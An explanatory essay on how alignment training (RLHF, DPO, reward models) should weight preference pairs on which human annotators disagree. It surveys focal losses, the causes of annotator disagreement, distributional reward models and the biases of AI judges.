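# Should alignment training give more or less weight to human judgments that are genuinely ambiguous?

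## What is an ambiguous judgment, and what does it mean to weight it?

An AI assistant starts as a language model that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Companies then train it to answer requests in ways that people approve of. Much of this later training uses comparisons, in which a person reads a request and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The training procedure then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main tools of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

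People often disagree on a comparison, and someone then has to decide how much it should count in training. Machine learning researchers have two established, opposing answers. One is to give difficult examples more weight, because a model has the most left to learn from them. The other is to give doubtful labels less weight, because they may be wrong. A comparison that people disagree on can look like both a difficult example and a doubtful label.

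### From a choice to a training signal

The basic record is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers and a label showing which one a person prefers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

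Much of what annotators express never reaches the model. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to binary labels before training. Many public datasets contain no human choices. In the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, a language model scores the answers, and the higher-scoring answer becomes the "preferred" one.

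In an invented example, a parent asks an assistant how to read the messages on a sixteen-year-old's phone without the child finding out. Answer A explains how, while Answer B declines and suggests talking with the child. Seven of ten annotators prefer A, so the label share, meaning the fraction of annotators who prefer the first answer, is 0.7. The pair is contested, meaning that annotators are split on it, whatever the cause. Real datasets contain such splits. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refused, the other engaged with the idea, and the annotators disagreed about which was better.

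To train on such labels, developers usually build a reward model, a language model refitted so that it outputs a single score, r, for an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change it. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

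Training adjusts the reward model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a probability of 88%, and 2.13 if it gave that answer 12%. After the reward model is trained, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

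Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The derivation begins with the reinforcement-learning objective just described, whose best solution has a known form: each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving for the reward gives the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability, times a constant β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves

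$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for the prompt, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, with an implicit reward in place of the score, so arguments about the reward gap also apply to DPO.

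### Three properties that go by the name "difficult"

Research on preference data uses "difficult" in different senses. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define it by the model's behaviour. They train a model on half of a dataset, compute the loss on each pair in the other half, and call the pairs with the highest loss difficult. These are largely the same pairs that a model learns to rank correctly late in training. A hard pair of this kind need not be contested. One of their examples asks for 62944725 + 438869736559012. The preferred answer is the correct sum, and the rejected one is about a tenth of it. Anyone with a calculator would choose the correct answer, and any competent grader would score the two far apart. Yet the pair was close to the limit of what a seven-billion-parameter model could usefully learn from.

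*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a pair of answers as more difficult the closer their ratings in the dataset are. About half the pairs in the two datasets it examines differ by less than one point. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models that judge long research reports, also uses the score margin to control difficulty, and drops every pair more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. But a small-margin pair can be easy and uncontested. Suppose two answers to a question about Australia's capital are "Canberra", rated 8.4, and "The capital of Australia is Canberra", rated 8.5. All ten annotators might slightly prefer the full sentence, and a model would soon learn to rank full sentences higher.

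The pair about the phone is contested but is neither of these. Suppose each of the seven annotators who prefer A would give A a 9 and B a 2, and each of the three who prefer B would do the reverse. The average ratings are then 6.9 for A and 4.1 for B, a wide margin. A model that has already learned to score helpful answers highly will agree with the majority and put A first from the beginning of training. If the annotators had split five to five, both averages would be 5.5, and the dataset would show this sharply divided pair the same way it shows a pair of interchangeable answers.

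It is unclear whether the first two measures go together in practice. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three levels by loss and found that the rating margins, from a reward model and from GPT-4, overlapped heavily across the levels. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between margin and loss, but they describe its direction oddly. Read literally, their wording means that the pairs with the widest margins are the hardest to learn. Neither group counted how many people preferred each response. Pang and colleagues call small-margin pairs "ambiguous", but the ratings in their data come from language models, so a small margin isn't evidence that people disagreed.

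### Why ten people might split seven to three

A label share of 0.7 doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. The three who preferred the refusal might have been wrong, for example because they skimmed the request and took the phone's owner for the user's adult partner. An annotation error is a label that its annotator would withdraw on seeing the mistake. Errors can also be systematic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is false.

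Other splits come from an unclear task or from taste. Zhang and colleagues found annotators divided over two answers to the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One answer described itself as such a server, and the other started to behave like one. Both readings are fair, and a longer prompt would have made clear which was meant. Annotators also split over two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one 356 words long and the other 53. That split came from how much detail people like, not from a misreading.

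A value conflict is disagreement that remains even when every annotator understands the task and judges carefully, because they care about different things. In the phone example, suppose seven annotators put a parent's responsibility for the child first and three put the child's privacy first. Clearer instructions and more time would not change that split.

One way to tell mistakes, stable disagreements and ambiguity apart is to ask the annotators again. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) allow each annotator a separate true label, and count a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejects it. In their example, annotators label remarks as offensive or inoffensive. One annotator always marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive and another never does, and both stand by their labels on review, so their difference is stable. Both change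 their labels for "Oh, that's just perfect" between rounds because the remark itself is ambiguous. An annotator who does not find "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive marks it as offensive once by mistake. Asking again is less useful for separating taste from values, since people stand by both.

Other researchers separate genuine disagreement from error differently, and their choice determines which judgments stay in the data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) aims to model genuine disagreement while filtering out errors, but it counts a disagreement as genuine only if annotators agree on which answer is better and differ over how much better it is. The split over the phone would not qualify. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, three annotators with doctorates ranked the reports independently and agreed 63% of the time, rising to about 85% after discussion.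 Discussion evidently cleared up many misreadings, though it may also have persuaded some annotators to give way. The researchers discarded items that still had no consensus, reasoning that each report might have its own merits and none be the clear winner. This rule removes the disagreements closest to a conflict of values, while those that discussion can resolve stay in the data.

### Two strategies

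The first strategy concentrates training on the examples that a model still gets wrong. Once a reward model assigns 99% probability to the right answer, it learns almost nothing from training on that pair again, and thousands of such pairs can outweigh the few it could still learn from. These methods therefore multiply the loss on each example by a factor that is larger where the model does badly. The best known is the focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. The strategy assumes that the labels are correct, so that a large loss means the model still has something to learn from the example.

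The second strategy treats a large loss as a sign that the label may be wrong. A model that fits a wrong label learns something false, and a flexible model can fit many wrong labels if it trains for long enough. Methods in this tradition remove suspect examples, reduce their weight, or use a noise-robust loss, which is designed so that wrong labels have little or no effect on what the model learns. Disagreement among annotators is a common reason to suspect a label. Zhang and colleagues mention that the original release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, left out pairs with high disagreement, which they had to restore. Lambert lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal as an open question in the field.

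### Weight and target

Both strategies are called reweighting, but a training method can change two separate things. The sample weight is how strongly an example influences the model during training. The training target is the prediction that would minimise the loss on that example.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to answer A in the case of the phone, and let training use all ten labels. The average loss on the pair is

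$$\ell(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the reward gap is p − 0.7, which is zero when p = 0.7, at a gap of about 0.85. The training target therefore equals the label share, and a loss with this property is called a proper loss. If the pair has a sample weight of 5, the slope becomes 5(p − 0.7), which is steeper but still zero at p = 0.7. A weight of one fifth makes the slope gentler and also leaves the target at 0.7.

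Suppose instead that the developers take a majority vote first and record only that A won. The loss is −log p and the slope is p − 1, which is negative for every p below 1, so the target is now certainty and training keeps widening the gap. Reducing the pair's weight slows the widening, but it doesn't change the target or recover the three annotators' judgments that the vote discarded. Only a weight of zero removes the target, and the model's prediction then depends on what it has learned from other pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on soft labels, which state the label share, with one trained on the majority's choice.

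Weights still matter because real models cannot fit every example perfectly, and the weights affect which examples they fit more closely. Suppose a second request is so similar to the parent's that the model gives both pairs the same p, although only one annotator in ten prefers compliance for the second. With equal weights, the best shared prediction is 0.4, halfway between 0.7 and 0.1. Doubling the weight of the first pair moves it to 0.5.

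The two ideas are easy to confuse in DPO. Lambert writes that the method weights every pair equally, while Rafailov and colleagues point out that its updates are larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly. Both are right, because no outside multiplier favours any pair, but cross-entropy has a built-in factor that grows with the model's mistake. In the phone example, each of the seven labels pushes p up with a force of 1 − p, and each of the three pushes it down with a force of p. The forces balance when 7(1 − p) = 3p, which again gives p = 0.7, so the built-in factor makes the target equal the label share.

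An added multiplier can upset that balance if it treats the labels within one pair differently. If each of the three dissenting labels gets double weight, as it might under a method that emphasises surprising labels, the target falls to 7/13, or 0.54. If each gets half weight, as it might under a method that discounts surprising labels, the target rises to 7/8.5, or 0.82. The focal loss can also shift the target, because its factor depends on the model's prediction and so differs between the seven majority labels and the three dissenting ones.

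## Why do annotators disagree, and do reward models notice?

How much a contested pair should count in training depends on why annotators disagree about it. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement can be a sign of real ambiguity, challenging the long-held assumption among dataset builders that each item has one right label and that an annotator who gives another has made a mistake. Later work on disagreement includes Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), which studied judgments on whether one sentence follows from another, and Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues (2023) separated sloppy annotation from ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity is the main cause of disagreement when people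 label offensive language.

Zhang and colleagues asked the same question about preferences between AI answers and, as far as they know, were the first to do so for general requests.

### How often annotators split

The researchers used two existing datasets and, with the creators' support, released each annotator's labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each. Annotators either say which answer is better, and whether it is slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted one score from the other to get a preference, counting a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant.

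*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. A pair with two people slightly for A and two slightly for B would not qualify. Even with this exclusion, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides for 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

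Half of the labels in MultiPref come from screened experts, yet *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that two experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. (This is higher than 39% because Jha also counts it as disagreement when one annotator picks a winner and the other calls a tie.) Jha then sorted the pairs by how far apart in quality the two AI models behind the answers were. Expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and on 51% of pairs from widely separated ones. Each group had only two annotators per pair, so a tie-breaking rule decided many of these majorities, but the lack of any trend is more evidence that contested pairs and small-margin pairs are different things.

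### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed, and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Class | Cause | What annotators split over, for example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
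|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Underspecified prompt | Describing a database server or imitating one | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on a gift necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
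| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum or calling it impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | The video game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | A wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

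Each column adds up to about 160%, because one pair can have several causes. With samples this small, the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points.

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and more than three quarters of the disagreements involve things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors play a part in a minority of cases, but that category covers mistakes in the answers rather than in the annotations. One annotator may overlook a false statement and would withdraw the label if someone pointed it out, while another may see the same statement, think it trivial and stand by the label. The researchers also inferred the causes from reading the pairs, so they would mistake a careless click on two answers of different length for a disagreement about length. The true share of annotation errors could therefore be lower or higher than the table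 suggests.

Some independent evidence suggests that people apply stable priorities of their own. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of AI-written stories overall and on separate qualities such as clarity and emotional immediacy. For six of the seven, the overall choice followed one of these qualities much more closely than random answers would, and the annotators differed in which qualities mattered most. Seven people are too few to show how common each set of priorities is.

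So a split that isn't an error is usually not a value conflict either. Annotators can disagree about whether a comparison of hot pots should have headings without disagreeing about morals. Value conflicts are most likely among the refusals, but not every split over a refusal is one. The garbled sum raises no question of values, and two refusals may differ only in tone. The number of value conflicts in a dataset also depends heavily on its prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection of harmful requests, and safety comes up in 16% of its diverging pairs. It comes up in none of the diverging pairs the researchers coded in HelpSteer2.

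This is a problem for both approaches to reweighting. If a developer gives contested pairs less weight because the labels may be mistakes, the model mostly loses information about length, format and unclear requests. Giving those pairs more weight to respect differences in values mostly trains the model harder on the same disagreements about length and format. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish the pet owner's question from the hot pots example.

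### When the format forces a choice

Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. Suppose three annotators find two answers equally good but must choose one. If each picks at random, they will split on about three out of four such pairs, and those pairs will look contested even though no annotator preferred either answer.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did not force participants to choose between answers. Twenty Malaysians saw prompts on subjects such as religion, language and working life, each with three AI answers. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, with the option to accept all three or none, and gave a short reason. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts in the final data.

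On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. Participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. One prompt was about using Malay, the national language, in a private company. All three judges accepted an answer with pragmatic workplace advice, and two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business norms. A procedure that keeps only the most popular answer would have counted the second one as rejected.

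Chua and colleagues conclude that forced choices can create artificial convergence, because the data always contain a winner. The same loss of information can also create artificial disagreement. Two people who would accept both answers may pick different ones, and the dataset then records them as disagreeing.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because general leniency is enough to produce it. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each judgment were independent and had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, at least two of three judges would accept about 72% of answers, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such answers. Evidence that different answers appeal to different cultural outlooks therefore has to come from the written reasons, and the paper presents only a selection of these. A "majority" here is also just two people. The researchers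 chose prompts likely to divide opinion, and fewer than half of the 44 people they selected are in the final sample. They present the work as a diagnosis of a measurement problem and make no claim about Malaysians in general.

The measurement problem doesn't depend on their sample. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal little about why annotators disagree. They assume that annotators with no preference choose between the answers with equal probability. An even split could then mean that everyone wavers, that two equal camps hold firm and opposite views, or that nobody has a preference. Likewise, the seven-to-three split over the parent's request to read a child's messages could reflect ten firm opinions, or four people who prefer A and six with no preference, three of whom happened to pick each answer. More labels of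 the same kind can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same annotators again and letting them abstain can.

An annotator can also be torn between two answers. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference, such as when choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag from a runaway trolley, from conflict, such as when choosing whether to save one's mother or a thousand strangers. If annotators have to pick one option, their answer doesn't show either state, and those in conflict may answer arbitrarily. An annotator who cares about both parental responsibility and a teenager's privacy might choose response A on Monday and response B on Tuesday, and neither label would be a mistake.

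Allowing ties can also give annotators a way to avoid difficult comparisons. In the aesthetic judgments that *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) examines, the annotators who called the most ties agreed least with the consensus, which suggests that some of them were doing this. In Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two AI models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties are most frequent between closely matched models, where one would expect users to have no real preference.

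However, forced choice can't explain most of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref let annotators call a tie, HelpSteer2 let them give equal scores, and pairs on which every annotator was nearly indifferent don't count as diverging.

### Reward gaps on split pairs

If a reward model reflected disagreement, the gap between the rewards it gives two responses would be smaller when annotators disagreed about which was better than when they agreed. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a small open language model from Meta, and measured the gaps on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one version on the majority's choice and another on each annotator's label separately, which should make the target probability for a response equal to the share of annotators who preferred it.

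Neither version reliably distinguished the two kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, for example, a model trained to predict the annotators' combined scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs and 0.86 apart where most annotators saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 points on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the sharply split ones, which is closer to the gap for agreed pairs than for ties. Training a language model against such rewards would push it towards one side of a sharp split nearly as hard as towards an answer that annotators agree is better.

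Training on all the labels shrank the reward gaps on agreed and contested pairs alike. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on ties. Both drops correspond to cutting the reward gap by about half. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also reports smaller gaps with soft labels than with majority labels. Such a model is less confident in general, but that doesn't help anyone find the contested pairs.

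This is consistent with the arithmetic by which training on all labels leads to the label share, because that arithmetic describes a pair the model can fit perfectly. On a new pair, the model has to predict disagreement from the text alone, and it has only a handful of labels per training pair from which to learn what divides people.

The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen sharply split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When the researchers treated a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement, their Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref: Skywork, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.49, and Nemotron, with 70 billion,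 scored 0.40.

### A reward with a spread

An answer that everyone finds mediocre gets the same single score as one that half the annotators love and half hate. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a bell curve with a mean and a spread instead of one number. The curves for two answers determine a third curve, for the difference between their scores. The area under that curve within 0.5 points of zero is the predicted share of ties, the area from 0.5 to 1.5 points on either side is the share of slight preferences, and the rest is the share of significant ones. Training adjusts the means and spreads until these shares match the annotators' labels. A pair counts as divisive when the spreads are large compared with the distance between the means.

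Another model, built for HelpSteer2, predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It rates an answer as divisive when both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

On MultiPref, the bell-curve model reached an AUROC of 0.615, against 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, the score-predicting model reached 0.648, against 0.489 for the best conventional model. Both gains are about 0.16. The bell-curve model predicted which answer annotators preferred as accurately as the conventional models did, while the score-predicting model was about two percentage points less accurate.

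The improvement is real but modest, and the gain over Skywork on MultiPref is only 0.12. A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 ranks an agreed pair as more contested than a split one about a third of the time. A developer who used it to remove contested pairs from training, or to treat them differently, would flag many uncontested pairs and miss many contested ones.

### AI judges

Developers often have a language model compare answers in place of people, both to test other models and to produce training labels. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge a widely used prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of agreed pairs and 73.8% of diverging ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner for 64.6% of agreed pairs and 57.3% of diverging ones, but 65.0% of the sharply split pairs.

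When people were split between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it favoured one that suggested a solution or professional help over one that only said it couldn't help. When a prompt was unclear, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant.

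These leanings affect how developers rank their models. The researchers used their score-predicting model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. For 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply, and WildBench's AI judge favoured the complying answer every time. For six others, one answer asked for clarification, and that answer lost in five cases. If a company decided that its model should refuse whenever a fair number of people would want it to, or ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the model would lose points for following that policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from such benchmarks. That would end the penalty, but the benchmarks would no longer measure how models respond to those prompts.

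Some of the judges' decisiveness is an artefact of the order in which they see the answers. Jha showed three openly available AI judges each MultiPref pair in both orders, and they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. All three also agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by roughly four to seven percentage points.

Other experiments suggest that language models do contain information about where people disagree, and that a single verdict discards it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), different AI models classified the same texts and disagreed much more on those that had divided human coders. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions could reply that the answer was hard to say, and they were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed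 less. Both were classification tasks with defined categories, so the results may not carry over to open-ended preferences. Developers can also train models to provide this information directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes AI judges to predict the whole distribution of human preferences instead of one winner.

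## Why give hard examples more weight?

Researchers first gave hard examples more weight because almost all of their data was easy, not because annotators disagreed. The best-known method, the focal loss, comes from object detection, the task of finding and naming the things in a photograph. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) wanted to train a detector that examines about 100,000 regions of each image in a single pass. Only a few of those regions contain an object, and a half-trained model already classifies most of the rest correctly as background.

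Each easy region still has a small cross-entropy loss, and the small losses add up. Suppose the model gives the right label 99% probability on 100,000 background regions and 10% on 100 regions with objects. The background then contributes a total loss of about 1,005 and the objects only 230, so four fifths of the loss comes from regions with almost nothing left to teach. The focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model improves:

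$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, and γ sets how strongly the formula down-weights easy examples. At γ = 0 the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, which in the example cuts the background's total loss to about 0.1 and leaves the objects' total at 187.

An example's sample weight depends on the slope of its loss, and the slope doesn't shrink by quite the same factor, because the factor itself changes with p. Lin and colleagues give a formula for the slope, from which the last two columns follow:

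| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Push under cross-entropy | Push under focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.87 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |

Under cross-entropy, an example whose correct label the model gives a 10% probability produces a gradient nine times as large as one whose correct label it gives 90%. The focal loss raises that ratio to about 380.

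The focal loss raised the detector's average precision to 34.0 out of 100, from 31.1 with a cross-entropy loss that balanced objects against background. On a larger network, the focal loss scored 36.0, while the best version of online hard example mining, which trains only on the regions with the highest loss, scored 32.8.

Lin and colleagues note that their method does the opposite of a robust loss, which treats examples with large errors as probable outliers and gives them less weight. Their method therefore relies on the labels being correct, which is reasonable for photographs, since people seldom disagree about whether a region contains a dog.

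### Hard first or easy first?

Curriculum learning, a rival approach that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009, trains a model on easy examples before showing it the full range. Self-paced learning is a variant that uses the model's own loss to decide which examples are easy, and admits examples with higher losses as training goes on. It therefore postpones the high-loss examples that hard-example mining would pick.

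Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, find weaknesses in prioritizing either easy or hard examples. Starting with easy examples can keep mislabelled ones out of early training, but it gives no way to skip what the model already knows. Training on hard examples avoids that repetition but tends to select mislabelled ones.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A curriculum like Bengio's changes the order of training but eventually counts every example equally, while hard-example mining changes which examples count at all. A curriculum would introduce the contested pair about the sixteen-year-old's phone late, without changing its training target.

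### Focal losses in reward models

Preference data can have the same imbalance as photographs. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model for a Chinese family of language models, trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs. Its developers worried that the model would overfit to the many easy ones, and used this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{\gamma}\log P$$

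P is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and γ is again 2. The discount applies only when the model ranks the pair correctly. The factor is 0.25 when P is 75% and 0.04 when P is 90%. A pair that the model puts at exactly 50% keeps its full weight, whereas the original focal loss would cut it to a quarter. This version therefore gives more weight to evenly contested pairs, though the developers didn't design it for them. They handled conflicting preferences with different system prompts, instructions placed before the text to specify what kind of preference applies. That helps when two domains need different standards, but two annotators who disagree about the same request would still share a prompt.

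The report introduces the loss without comparing it with plain cross-entropy. Miao, Liang and Du (2026) don't isolate the effect in *AdaJudge* either. They trained reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs, weighting each pair by (1 − p)^γ, with γ between 0.5 and 0.9, and by a second factor that grows with the strength of the annotators' preference. These weights can work against each other. If the model wrongly ranks a pair with a slight preference, the first weight is large and the second is small. Their largest model scored 71.1 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, against 67.3 for simpler designs, but those designs used the same loss, so the gain is evidence only for the architecture.

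*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared loss functions, including a focal loss with and without an added penalty, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss consistently did best. But the team had already favoured hard examples when it assembled its data. An early version of the reward model ranked ordinary safety pairs correctly, so the researchers dropped those and kept the adversarial ones, whose prompts disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. This left fewer easy pairs for a focal loss to down-weight. The result is a reason to doubt that the focal term helps on a curated set of 80,000 pairs, but it is weaker evidence about a raw set of millions.

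### Hard problems with checkable answers

The evidence for hard examples is better where a program can check the answer. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to each problem. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the method then subtracts the group's average score. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the right answers with a strength of 0.75 and discourages the wrong ones with a strength of 0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

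The researchers had each model attempt every problem several times to measure its success rate. They then trained it on a tenth of the problems, chosen in one of four ways, for the same number of steps each time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by this many percentage points:

| Problems used | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
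| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Middle tenth | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 |

Training on easy problems is clearly a waste. The hardest problems have a much smaller advantage over a random selection than over easy problems, between one and five points. On a second task, which involves tracking objects as they change places, training on the hardest problems raised the smallest model's score by 13.6 points, while training on a random selection lowered it by 1.6. However, each selection was a tenth of the training set, which was only 12 problems. The hardest subset was also the only one to improve results on a much harder mathematics test, but only by one question out of fifteen.

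Pikus and colleagues explain their results by how often a group contains both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34% of training steps on the hardest problems and 4% on the easiest. Mixed groups are most common when a model succeeds about half the time, and a problem it never solves teaches it nothing, so the explanation isn't a reason to prefer extreme difficulty. Sun and colleagues (2025), whose work Pikus and colleagues discuss, aim for moderate difficulty and reach a given level of performance 25% to 65% faster than ordinary GRPO. The two findings are probably compatible, because GSM8K is easy for these models and many of its hardest problems may be only moderately hard for them.

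Other researchers have given extra weight to hard cases where a program can't mark an answer right or wrong. *Focal Reward* (2026) uses rubrics, which score an answer on separate criteria, and gives more weight to the criteria that are still hard for the model. It beat fixed weights at every model size tested, without doing worse on the easy criteria. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) adds a hardness coefficient to three training methods, including DPO, and each did better on safety tests than its unweighted version. The preferred answers in its training data are curated refusals, and one of the tests counts a higher refusal rate as better.

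In both cases, someone decided what a good answer was before training began. If the curated answer to the parent's request had been a refusal, the model would have learned to refuse sooner because of the extra weight, even though seven of the ten annotators preferred the answer that helped.

### The case for emphasising borderline judgments

There is still a good argument for giving contested judgments more weight. Suppose a model has learned to help a parent set up controls on a six-year-old's tablet, and to refuse to help someone read an ex-partner's messages. Nearly everyone agrees with both judgments, but the model won't learn from another thousand like them how to respond to a parent who wants to monitor a sixteen-year-old's phone. If there is a line between care and intrusion, it runs through cases like this one, so their labels provide most of the information about where it is. Existing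 reward models also have more to learn about these cases, since Zhang and colleagues found that the models score pairs on which people sharply disagree almost as decisively as pairs on which they agree.

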